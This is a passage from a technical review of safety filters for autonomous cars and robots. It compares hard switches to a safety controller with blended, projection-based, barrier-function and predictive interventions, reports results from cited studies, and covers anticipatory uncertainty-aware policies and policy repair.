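Initialisation does not help when the two controllers compute different commands for the same situation. A controller of the form $a = Fs$ has no memory to reset, and an emergency may require the command that causes the jolt. Designers can limit how fast the command may change and include that limit when they compute the recoverable set. Sahin and colleagues do this by letting the filter command only rates of change, at most 0.6 radians per second for the steering and 12.8 kilonewtons per second for the drive and brake force. The computed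 boundary then allows for the time the steering and brakes need.

Limiting jerk reduces the time gained by switching late. If the car at 15 m/s builds up its braking evenly over one second, at a jerk of 8 m/s³, it needs 21.2 metres to stop instead of 14.1. The safety controller therefore has to take over about half a second sooner, which leaves 2.3 of the 2.8 extra seconds for gathering evidence.

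## Graded interventions in place of a hard switch

Limiting jerk softens a hard switch, but a single controller still supplies the whole command. In a graded intervention, the size of the correction depends on the danger. Engineers have built such interventions by mixing the two controllers' actions, by replacing the learned action with the nearest permitted one, and by writing a rule that brakes harder as the risk rises.

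### Mixing the learned and the safe action

AutoSafe, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, executes a weighted average of the two actions:

$$
a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}} .
$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the learned policy alone controls the car, to 1, where the safety controller alone does. If the learned policy commands a constant speed and the safety controller commands braking at 8 m/s², a weight of 0.25 produces braking at 2 m/s².

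The weight depends on the safety margin, rescaled to a number $\tilde\Delta$ that is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at the boundary where a hard switch would take over:

$$
\lambda = \frac{e^{\,p(1-\tilde\Delta)}-1}{e^{\,p}-1} .
$$

The number $p$ sets the sharpness of the transition. With a low $p$, the safety controller comes in early and gradually, and with a high $p$, it stays out until the margin is nearly gone.

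| Margin $\tilde\Delta$ | Weight at sharpness 1 | Weight at sharpness 10 | Weight at sharpness 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the braking example, a car at half margin would brake at 3 m/s² with a sharpness of 1, but at about 0.05 m/s² with a sharpness of 10, too gently for anyone to notice.

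The formula is motivated by the smallest weight on the safe action that keeps the chance of an unsafe action below a chosen limit. Suppose the learned action has a margin of −0.2, after a deduction for its uncertainty, and the safe action has a margin of +0.3. If the margin changes linearly between the two actions, the weight must be at least 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. AutoSafe does not calculate this while running, because uncertainty estimates from a network in training are unreliable. The exponential formula keeps the main features, with the weight rising as the margin shrinks and reaching 1 at the boundary.

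AutoSafe learns the sharpness together with the policy, within a range of 1 to 25. In a cart-pole test where the task pulled the cart away from the position the safety controller steers towards, the learned sharpness went up, and the safety controller had less influence at the same margin. This is sensible if the task score is what matters, but a car that learned its sharpness from a reward for quick trips might well end up near 25, which is close to a hard switch.

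A simpler way to mix is to replace the step of a hard switch with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Car-Following*, did this for two car-following policies, a cautious one for when the car ahead strongly influences the driver behind and a more relaxed one for other times. The cautious policy's weight is $\sigma((I-I_0)/\beta)$, where $I$ measures that influence, $I_0$ is the threshold and $\beta$ sets the width of the transition. With a hard switch, the results depended heavily on the exact threshold. The sigmoid version did best for most of the seven pairs of cars they simulated. But a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so even when $I$ is $2\beta$ above the threshold, the relaxed policy still contributes 12% of the command. That is harmless when both policies can follow a car, but in an emergency a safety controller must determine the whole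 command.

### AutoSafe against a hard switch

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a Simplex-type hard switch in four simulated tasks, using the same safety controller and safety margin for both. The table gives averages over five training runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Task | Score, hard switch | Score, AutoSafe | Violations, hard switch | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
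| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 ± 4.1 | −131.2 ± 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a small drone to a target | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 740.8 ± 27.2 | 50 | 0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 1,880.5 ± 461.8 | 2,015.2 ± 757.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The hard switch scored higher on the glucose task. On the walking task, AutoSafe's lead was far smaller than the spread between runs. AutoSafe won decisively on the drone task, but mostly because the policy behind the hard switch barely learned to fly. When a hard switch overrides a policy, the policy's action has no effect on what happens next, so the policy has little to learn from. A separate cart-pole experiment shows this directly. When the target lay 0.1 or 0.2 metres from where the safety controller steers, interventions by the hard switch stopped declining after about 20,000 training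 steps, while AutoSafe's weight kept falling.

None of these tasks involves driving, and none of the scores measures jerk. The comparison is good evidence that mixing helps a policy learn with a guard in place, but much weaker evidence about the ride in a finished car whose policy no longer changes.

The scores also depend on the threshold $\Delta_{\min}$. The table uses 0.5 for the drone and the walking robot, so both methods reserve half the margin. At 0.75, the hard switch did better on the walking task, scoring 1,969.6 against AutoSafe's 1,479.2, with no violations for either. AutoSafe starts correcting before the threshold, which can reduce performance if the threshold is already cautious.

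Cao and colleagues also trained AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole. A Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, issued 50 commands a second while a separate workstation updated the policy. As the policy improved over three runs, the safety controller's weight fell, and no unsafe behaviour occurred. The test shows that the method can run on a small computer and tolerates real sensors, though a cart on a rail can be pushed only along one axis.

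### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

Suppose an obstacle stands in a car's path, and the car must move at least 1.5 metres to either side to clear it. The learned policy steers for a point 2 metres to the left and the safety controller for a point 2 metres to the right. Either would clear the obstacle, but an equal mixture of the two steers the car straight into it.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) raises this objection to systems that average a human operator's commands with a robot's. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that such failures can occur even among stationary obstacles, and that their timing is very hard to predict.

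If the sideways movement is proportional to the steering command, every weight between 0.125 and 0.875 leads to a collision in this example. With AutoSafe's formula and a sharpness of 1, the weight lies in that range for margins from 0.81 down to 0.08. With a sharpness of 10, it does so only for margins from 0.21 down to 0.01. Mixing was meant to make the intervention gentler, but a gentler mixture keeps the car on a collision course for longer.

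AutoSafe's derivation assumes that the margin changes linearly between the two actions. Here the car clears the obstacle by half a metre with either action, so the margin should also be half a metre for every action in between. But midway between them, the car is 1.5 metres short of clearing the obstacle. Cao and colleagues prove that small departures from linearity need only a small extra reserve, but this departure is larger than the half-metre margin.

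The objection hardly applies to the tasks that Cao and colleagues tested, where the recoverable set is an ellipse and the model of the machine is linear. Because the model is linear, a mixed action leads to a state on the straight line between the states that the two pure actions would produce. An ellipse contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if both actions keep the machine inside for the next cycle, any mixture does too. An obstacle in the road breaks this property by cutting a hole in the safe region. In an additional test with a drone and an obstacle, Cao and colleagues removed the hole by describing the obstacle with flat planes that the drone had to stay on one side of. For a car, this would mean choosing which side of the obstacle to pass on before mixing any actions.

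If one controller would cruise and the other would brake, averaging their commands produces weaker braking. The braking may be too weak, but it does not leave the car somewhere neither controller would have. At a junction, averaging can do so. If one controller would clear the crossing and the other would stop before it, the car can end up standing in the middle.

AutoSafe has a hard trigger for emergencies, which restores the protection of a hard switch. If the monitor detects that the margin has reached zero, or that the learned action would bring it there, the weight jumps to 1 and the safety controller takes over completely. In the swerving example, the mixture would drive towards the obstacle until the trigger fired, and the safety controller would then steer fully to the right. If the recoverable set is correct, the car gets past the obstacle.

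The trigger doesn't prevent the mixture from causing the emergency, because it checks the state or the learned action and never the mixture that the machine is about to execute. The learned policy alone would have gone left without any trouble, whereas the mixed command uses up the margin and ends in a late, full swerve, the jolt that mixing was meant to avoid. AutoSafe also behaves like any other hard switch when danger is sudden. If a child runs out from behind a van, for example, the margin may fall from 0.8 to zero within a cycle or two.

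Errors in the underlying model also affect the trigger. With the threshold at 0, AutoSafe still averaged one violation each on the drone and walking tasks. But leaving out the trigger is probably worse. AdaLam, an earlier mixing method in the same comparison, has no such trigger and averaged about 47,000 violations on the drone task, though the number varied enormously between runs. The missing trigger may not explain the whole difference, because AdaLam also sets its weight based only on task performance.

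A mixture can be provably safe if the weight comes from a simulation of the safety controller. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes one such method, safe blending, in which the monitor simulates the safety controller from the present state and sets the weight from the smallest margin along that path. According to the paper, the mixture is a poor compromise near the boundary between a controller that pushes forward and one that brakes fully, and a method that looks for the best permitted action performs better.

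### Choosing the nearest permitted action

Projection, which Sahin and colleagues used on the skidpad, applies the permitted action closest to the learned policy's proposal. With an obstacle ahead, the permitted steering commands form two separate groups, one for passing on each side, and the filter picks from the group nearer to the proposal. Because the filter tests the action the car will execute, it never averages a safe left swerve and a safe right swerve into a command that steers into the obstacle.

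The permitted actions usually come from a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, and for which some available action always satisfies

$$
\dot h \ge -\gamma h .
$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. At every control cycle the filter solves

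$$
\min_a \; \lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h .
$$

The simplest barrier for a car approaching a stopped object is the distance $d$ itself. Distance shrinks at the closing speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \gamma d$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. At 15 m/s and with $\gamma$ = 0.5 per second, the filter doesn't intervene until the object is 30 metres away. From there the speed has to fall in proportion to the distance, which takes a deceleration of $\gamma v$, or 7.5 m/s² at the start. With $\gamma$ = 0.25 per second, the filter begins braking at 60 metres, with an initial deceleration of 3.75 m/s².

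The braking still starts abruptly. If the learned policy is holding its speed, the commanded deceleration jumps from zero to 7.5 m/s² from one control cycle to the next. With 50-millisecond cycles, the commanded jerk is 150 m/s³, although real brakes would take longer to respond. The car brakes hardest at the start, at exactly twice the steady rate that would have stopped it in the same distance, and after one second the deceleration has dropped to 4.5 m/s². The filter with $\gamma$ = 0.5 acts about a second sooner than a hard switch that waits until 14.1 metres and brakes at 8 m/s², but it is hardly any softer.

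The jump disappears if the same condition also applies to the slack in the speed rule, $\gamma d - v$, which is how far the car's speed is below its limit. The slack too may then shrink only in proportion to its size. Engineers call this a high-order barrier. With both constants at 0.5, braking starts at a distance of 60 metres, rises from zero to 2.8 m/s² over two seconds, and then fades.

| Rule, for a car at 15 m/s | Braking starts at | Deceleration at the start | Highest deceleration |
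|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch at the last moment | 14.1 m | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Closing speed at most 0.5 × distance | 30 m | 7.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Closing speed at most 0.25 × distance | 60 m | 3.75 m/s² | 3.75 m/s² |
| High-order barrier, both constants 0.5 | 60 m | 0 | 2.8 m/s² |

The rule can also require more braking than the car can deliver. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with $\gamma$ = 0.5, it would require 15 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can achieve. No available action then satisfies the rule, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cao and colleagues had this problem with a barrier filter in their comparison. They built the barrier directly from the limits on position and angle, and the optimisation often had no solution near the boundary. On the cart-pole task, the filter averaged 43.8 violations, while the hard switch had none. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved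 the filter, so the result is stronger evidence against carelessly designed barriers than against projection.

### Barriers that look ahead

Plain barriers also consider only the present state, as Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. This can lead to abrupt interventions or to failure a few seconds later. For example, a barrier that measures only the distance to the edge of the road contains no information about the bend ahead.

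A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions over the next few seconds that keeps the car safe throughout and ends in a state from which the safety controller can take over. Among all such sequences, the filter picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the learned policy's proposal, executes that action, and searches again at the next cycle. If a search fails, the car can carry on with the rest of the previous sequence. Zhou and colleagues' monitor searches for an escape in much the same way, but the result only determines which controller drives, whereas a predictive filter can change the proposed action slightly. The drawback is that the filter has to solve a difficult optimisation problem many times a second.

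Dallas and colleagues moved that work to the training stage. They used reachability analysis to compute how safe each state is over the coming seconds, trained a neural network to predict the result, and used the network as the barrier. Few random states lie close to the boundary, so informative training examples are hard to find. They calculated trajectories that only just stay on the road and trained the network on states along them. With a small network and a short training run, this cut the failure rate from 66% to 30%. The best networks still had a failure rate of 8%, so the barrier is an estimate and does not guarantee safety.

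They then tested it in a full-size electric car on an oval track six metres wide, with 20-metre straights and 12-metre-radius bends. A human driver tried to race while the filter corrected the commands. As the car entered the bends, the filter reduced the drive torque by more than 1,200 newton metres, which slowed it from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s, and the car stayed on the track. In one bend the driver steered too little, and a simulation showed that the car would have left the road without the filter. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

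The filter slowed the car early enough, but its steering corrections near the edge were large, reaching 0.6 radians in a car with a steering range of 0.71.

Human drivers supplied the commands both here and in the skidpad test by Sahin and colleagues, who also tested their filter with an autonomous racing controller supplying the commands. In the autonomous test, the car stayed in its corridor, and its lap time varied by only 3.1% between three versions of the filter. That figure does not measure how the lap times would compare with a lap driven without a filter.

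*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a hard switch with projection by having 83 people drive a car-racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Some drove without help, some with a hard switch that took over at the last possible moment, and some with a barrier filter. People rated the barrier filter higher than the hard switch for comfort, satisfaction and their sense of being in control, and it protected them at least as well. This is the most direct evidence that people prefer graded corrections, though it comes from drivers whose own commands the system was changing. Robotaxi passengers give no driving commands, so part of the advantage would not carry over to them.

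Oh and colleagues also note that a barrier generally protects a smaller set of states than the full recoverable set, so the learned policy has less freedom than it would under a hard switch.

### Braking in proportion to risk

A graded intervention can be a hand-written rule, without a learned policy or an optimisation problem. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre present such a rule for braking, called the fuzzy safety model. The name refers to fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

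The rule first checks whether another vehicle is moving sideways into the car's path. It then calculates two scores. The proactive score $P$ compares the gap with the distance the car would need if the vehicle ahead braked hard. It is 0 if comfortable braking would be enough and 1 if only maximum braking would. The critical score $C$ does the same on the assumption that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, so it becomes positive only when a collision is already in prospect. The requested deceleration is

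$$
b =
\begin{cases}
P\, b_{\text{comf}} & \text{if } C = 0 \\
b_{\text{comf}} + C\,(b_{\max} - b_{\text{comf}}) & \text{if } C > 0 .
\end{cases}
$$

Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking $b_{\text{comf}}$ at 3 m/s² and maximum braking $b_{\max}$ at 6 m/s². When a car is travelling at 30 m/s and a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s moves into its lane, the braking request starts to rise from zero at a gap of 132 metres, passes 1.5 m/s² at 93 metres and levels off at 3 m/s² at 55 metres. The critical score stays at zero until the gap falls to 8 metres.

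With a stopped object, little of this gradation remains. At 15 m/s, the braking request begins at about 53 metres. Four metres later it has reached only 0.6 m/s², but the critical score then turns positive and the request jumps to 3 m/s². Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores nearly coincide for stationary obstacles. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies another hard switch in the rule, where the critical score becomes a step from 0 to 1 if the car would already be slower than the vehicle ahead after its reaction time.

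The comparison covered the fuzzy model, RSS and two models from UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping on motorways. One of the UN models represents a "competent and careful" human driver, who brakes at about 7.6 m/s² once a collision is less than two seconds away. The other is a simple rule to brake at 6 m/s² when a vehicle has cut in too closely. RSS and both UN models either brake hard or do nothing.

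Mattas and colleagues tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways. They picked out the 99 most dangerous cut-ins, in which another vehicle moved into the lane close in front of a car. The human drivers had avoided a crash every time, so a model that crashed in simulation had wrongly classed the situation as unavoidable. To count false alarms, they used 243,897 pairs of vehicles that drove in neighbouring lanes and stayed in them.

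| Model | Avoidable cut-ins that ended in a crash (of 99) | False alarms (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| Simple UN rule | 14 | 0 |

The models that reacted only in an emergency raised almost no false alarms but missed up to a seventh of the cut-ins. In those cases, the human drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², because they saw the other vehicle coming and slowed early. The fuzzy model avoided the same crashes without braking harder than 4 m/s².

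The fuzzy model and RSS both avoided every crash, but the fuzzy model braked needlessly twenty times as often. Its needless braking was mild, and it braked hard less often than the human drivers. RSS braked rarely but hard each time, which Mattas and colleagues expect would surprise surrounding traffic. They had programmed it to brake at up to 7.6 m/s². At a lower setting it would brake more gently, but still either fully or not at all.

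How annoying the mild false alarms would be depends on how often they occur. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same data, report that the recordings cover stretches of about 420 metres. If a car had one such neighbour on every stretch, the fuzzy model would brake unnecessarily about every 6.5 kilometres and RSS about every 130 kilometres. The human drivers slowed down in 190,063 of the pairs, for all sorts of reasons, so a little extra slowing might go unnoticed in dense traffic, though it would be more conspicuous on an empty road.

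False alarms by RSS caused crashes in some of the simulated cut-ins. A slow vehicle was drifting gradually into the lane, and a much faster car would have passed it in time, but RSS made the car brake and the two collided. The fuzzy model checks whether the car will already be ahead when the paths cross and, if so, does not change its speed. However, RSS avoided a few crashes that the fuzzy model could not, because it brakes harder and so needs less room.

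Mattas and colleagues were testing a model they had proposed themselves, which later became part of the UN regulation. Under the regulation, a car should avoid any crash that the model avoids, but it need not brake in the same way.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the models independently in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They took 38 real near-crashes from an American study that had recorded ordinary people's driving, and replaced the driver's reaction with each model's. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash. The fuzzy model, now with comfortable braking set at 4 m/s² as in the regulation, avoided all of them, while the competent and careful driver model crashed in three.

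The fuzzy model started braking a median of 0.7 seconds before the human drivers, and in five cases more than two seconds before. In one case it reacted to a vehicle still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is overly careful, since small sideways movements trigger it long before a lane change begins. Some of the 0.7-second lead is probably due to how the study chose events. It identified most near-crashes by harsh braking or swerving, so drivers who slowed early and smoothly rarely appear in it. Olleja and colleagues suspect that their drivers were less careful than average, in which case a careful driver would also have braked sooner.

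## Avoiding danger early so that the switch is rarely needed

A graded filter such as AutoSafe corrects a learned policy's actions from outside, while the policy may keep outputting actions that hold the car's speed towards an obstacle. In anticipatory avoidance, the policy itself slows the car or moves it over well before the safety margin reaches a takeover threshold. If engineers turned the filter off, a car that relied on it would hit the obstacle, whereas a car with an anticipatory policy would still slow down.

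Slowing a little in advance helps a lot, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 8 m/s², a car that passes a row of parked vans at 12 m/s needs 9 metres to stop, compared with 14.1 metres at 15 m/s. If something appears 28 metres ahead, steady braking at 2.6 m/s² is enough at the lower speed, compared with 4 m/s² at the higher speed. Driving 500 metres of such a street at the lower speed takes 42 seconds instead of 33.

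A car can also slow down before it has identified what lies ahead. Calvagna, Ghosh and Soudjani (2023), in *Using Knowledge Awareness to improve Safety of Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign along five cells of road. Their controller followed a rule that any sign means "slow down", so it reacted before recognising the sign's type. They compared it with a controller that waits for full recognition, using 10,000 random sequences of sensor input. When details of the sign appeared one by one from a random point onwards, the waiting controller missed the stop in 65% of runs and braked in the last possible cell in the rest, while the anticipating controller never missed it. When the details arrived at irregular intervals, the anticipating controller missed the stop in about half of runs and the waiting controller in about 90%. Every sign in the test was a stop sign, so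 the results don't account for unnecessary slowing at other signs.

### A cost that rises with speed and uncertainty

Calvagna and colleagues wrote their rule by hand. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, obtained similar caution from a cost function, for small robots that learn from their own crashes. Such a robot has to experience collisions to learn what causes them, and they wanted those collisions to be slow ones. The cost of a planned manoeuvre is

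$$
C = C_{\text{task}} + \tilde P\,\lambda_{\text{coll}}\,v^2, \qquad \tilde P = L(\mu + \lambda_{\text{std}}\,\sigma).
$$

The task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ is low when the robot travels at its target speed. The other term multiplies a cautious estimate of the collision probability, $\tilde P$, by the square of the speed $v$. The constants $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ set the weights of collisions and uncertainty.

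To get $\tilde P$, Kahn and colleagues trained several neural networks to predict collisions from a camera image and a planned manoeuvre. They trained each network on a different random sample of the recorded runs and used dropout, which switches off random units, at each prediction. The average of the raw outputs is $\mu$, and their spread is $\sigma$. The outputs are mostly similar on familiar images but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, so $\sigma$ grows. The logistic function $L$ then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The spread has to be included before this step because $L$ maps all large negative numbers to nearly zero, which would hide the differences between outputs.

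At every step, the planner computes the cost of a fixed list of manoeuvres at various speeds and starts the one with the lowest cost. Suppose the task cost is the squared difference from a target of 1.2 m/s, $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ is 4, $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ is 1, and the collision probability does not depend on speed. The speed with the lowest cost is then $1.2/(1+4\tilde P)$. In a familiar corridor with $\mu = -3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the estimate $\tilde P$ is about 0.08 and the robot drives at 0.92 m/s. In an unfamiliar corridor with the same $\mu$ but $\sigma = 3$, $\tilde P$ is 0.5 and the speed drops to 0.40 m/s.

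The robot therefore slows in unfamiliar places without an explicit switch, whereas Richter and Roy's method switches to a more cautious behaviour when the input looks new. The speed falls gradually if $\sigma$ rises gradually, but when $\sigma$ jumps, for instance as the robot turns a corner, the speed that minimises the cost function also changes abruptly, because the function has no term for jerk.

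Kahn and colleagues had two objections to the usual arrangement, in which a trained failure predictor triggers a switch to a hand-designed safety controller. The predictor may classify a completely unfamiliar danger as safe, and the safety controller must be able to recover from any situation in which it takes over.

In a test of the method, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 m/s. Without the uncertainty term, it approached that speed but had fast collisions during training. With the term, its collisions were slower, though too high a $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ limited its final performance. Replacing the uncertainty term with a constant tested whether the benefit came merely from flying slower everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer but greatly reduced task performance. Raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$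 didn't make training safer either. The benefit therefore came from slowing down in the right places.

The results on real robots were weaker. A quadrotor had far fewer collisions with the uncertainty term but took longer to approach its target speed of 1.6 m/s. In experiments of about 15 minutes of driving each, a tenth-scale car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the term. With only two experiments per setting, that difference could be chance. After training, the car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, with or without the term.

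### Larger and faster vehicles

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applied the idea to fast off-road driving. Its networks predict a range of possible future rewards for each action, and the policy maximises the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. Suppose four of five networks predict a reward of 100 with certainty, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a rollover with zero reward. The pooled predictions give the rollover a 10% chance. The mean is still 90, but the worst tenth averages zero, so the policy avoids the action. In one simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one network had predicted the danger.

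Stachowicz and Levine also capped the car's speed and raised the cap only as the networks' uncertainty about higher speeds fell. In simulation on flat ground, their car rolled over 69 times during training, against 287 with a standard method, and reached a higher final speed (6.8 m/s instead of 5.9). A real tenth-scale car had two failures instead of four and also ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the networks could predict ordinary driving better because they had fewer crashes to fit. They add that full-scale automated driving would need a true safety constraint, which their method does not provide.

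*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to regulate the speed of a full-size off-road vehicle. A model predicts how far the vehicle may stray from each planned path. The planner penalizes a path when the region of possible positions overlaps an obstacle, so the vehicle slows for a narrow gap between trees but can drive fast across an open field. Penalizing uncertainty directly had proved hard to tune, because uncertainty is always large at high speed and often harmless. An earlier version with hand-set speed limits near hazards was also hard to tune, and too cautious.

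The vehicle covered about 3.3 km of varied terrain at an average of 6.2 m/s without separate driving modes. On another drive, it slid sideways through mud at up to 5 m/s near trees and hit nothing. But the model had no visual information about the ground, so it had not predicted the slide. The model mainly captures the variation in its training data, and a new situation does not necessarily raise its uncertainty.

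The racing car in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) follows an explicit rule for slowing down instead. When a classifier's uncertainty about the road layout falls within a set range, the rule cuts the requested speed to 90%. On an unfamiliar arrangement of cones, the car slowed for long stretches throughout the run. The rule is easy to inspect, but someone has to choose every step by hand.

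### Penalising the use of the emergency brake

Designers can also penalise a policy for triggering its safety controller, as Phan and colleagues did when they retrained their rover. Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, tried this on a left turn across oncoming traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. A neural network operated the accelerator, and a rule-based emergency brake took over when the car had just enough room to stop before the oncoming car's path. The network earned rewards for speed, lane-keeping and gentle acceleration, and lost 25 points at every time step in which the brake acted.

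In the three runs that Aksjonov and Kyrki report, the trained network either crossed in front of the other car or slowed to let it pass, and never triggered the brake. In one run, it stopped briefly by releasing the accelerator early. The network had no brake of its own, so it could avoid the penalty only by planning ahead.

Another network, trained without the penalty, relied on the safety controller when it had to give way. The controller braked the car to a full stop, which made the ride much less comfortable. The penalised network also stopped once, but its ride was more comfortable because it slowed early by itself instead of relying on the emergency brake.

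This is a small demonstration with one junction, one other car and apparently one trained network of each kind. The penalty may also have made the car drive more slowly than necessary. Even when the other car arrived late and the road was free, the penalised network drove well below the 25 km/h limit. Aksjonov and Kyrki attribute this to the other requirements it had to satisfy, including avoiding the emergency brake.

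### When a policy relies on its filter

If a filter prevents every collision during training, the policy cannot learn from collisions which of its actions were dangerous. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that such a policy may become dependent on the filter and perform badly without it, but does not consider this a problem if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports that view by proving that a policy trained behind a filter, with no safety term of its own, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints.

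Two methods from autumn 2026 train the policy with the safety filter active. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy maximises only its task reward and adapts to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a touchdown game with the same filter they will use afterwards, and they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

These results are compatible with the left-turn experiment if interventions reduce a policy's reward by different amounts in the two settings. A player loses ground when the filter interrupts, so avoiding interruptions increases the reward. In the left turn, the lost speed and comfort apparently reduced the reward too little to have the same effect. The optimality proof applies to whatever reward the designers chose. If that reward leaves out jerk and the driver behind, the policy that maximizes it may use the emergency brake routinely.

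Relying on the guard also undermines the case for redundancy. Mobileye's calculation of a very small combined failure rate assumes that each component rarely fails. A policy that relies on its guard for braking fails often on its own, so a fault in the guard becomes much more dangerous.

### Repairing a policy after interventions

Zhou and colleagues propose two versions of policy repair to remedy frequent switching. The simpler version runs the policy and the safety controller together, records the resulting safe trips, and trains the policy to reproduce them, repeating these steps until the safety controller no longer intervenes. However, the policy may have copied the safety controller's abrupt driving.

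Their improved version looks for the smallest change that makes the policy safe:

$$
\min \sum_{x} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}(x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to every state } x \text{ on the trip being safe.}
$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the commands of the original and the repaired policy in state $x$. The method starts from the safe trips that the simple version produces. It shifts them towards what the original policy would have done, as far as the safety constraints allow, and retrains the policy on the shifted trips. It then checks the policy with the safety controller again and repeats the process until the changes are negligible.

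On the simulated roundabout with the patch of road without grip, the two versions drove very differently.

| Driver | Average speed | Lowest speed | Variance of speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy alone | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.79 | 1.7 m |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 2.1 | 0.81 m |
| Simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 2.4 | 1.1 m |
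| Smallest-change repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.73 | 0.63 m |

The simple repair removed the interventions, but the speed remained uneven. When Zhou and colleagues restored the grip, the policy with this repair still steered inwards at that spot and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary. The policy with the smallest change stayed in the middle of the lane.

Both repairs dealt with a hazard that the policy had met repeatedly in the same place, so the test does not show how they would work on a new one. The stopping rule is also weak, because each round had ten trips, and a policy that needs an intervention on roughly every fourth trip could still complete ten trips without one.

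### Changing only the states that the policy cannot handle

Retraining a whole network can spoil behaviour that was already good. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave the original network unchanged and add a correction that a gate turns on and off:

$$
\pi_{\text{edited}}(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s).
$$

The original policy $\pi$ supplies the planned path, $\delta$ is a learned correction, and the gate $g$ is either 0 or 1. Guan and Li define the policy's feasible set as all states from which the original policy would keep the car safe indefinitely without correction. They call a state outside this set recoverable if some correction can bring the car safely back into it. In Simplex, the recoverable set instead depends on what the safety controller can do.

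One network estimates a score $F$ for whether the original policy will stay safe. Another estimates a score $G$, which is higher when the correction is likely to return the car to the feasible set and to do so quickly. The gate opens when $F$ falls below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and closes when $F$ exceeds 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 is a form of hysteresis.

This method resembles a hard switch because it has a gate, but the gate turns on a correction to the learned plan and can act much earlier. Guan and Li illustrate this with a recorded scene from the nuPlan dataset, in which a car approaches a red light and another vehicle enters from the side. The original policy braked and collided after 14.1 seconds. With the correction, the gate first opened at 9.0 seconds and was open for only 2.1 seconds in total. The car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed with 0.53 metres to spare.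 Without either of the first two corrections, it would have crashed.

Early avoidance may not be gentle or easy for others to predict. In this case, the car accelerated towards a red light and squeezed past another vehicle. That vehicle followed its recorded path regardless of what the car did, whereas a real driver might have braked or sped up.

Guan and Li then tested 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The correction repaired 117 of these (48%) and kept 1,451 of the other 1,464 safe (99.1%). They also retrained the whole network by reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios. The retrained network repaired slightly fewer and kept only 871 of the 1,464 safe (59.5%).

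| Policy | Old failures remaining | New failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244 | 0 | 244 |
| With gated correction | 127 | 13 | 140 |
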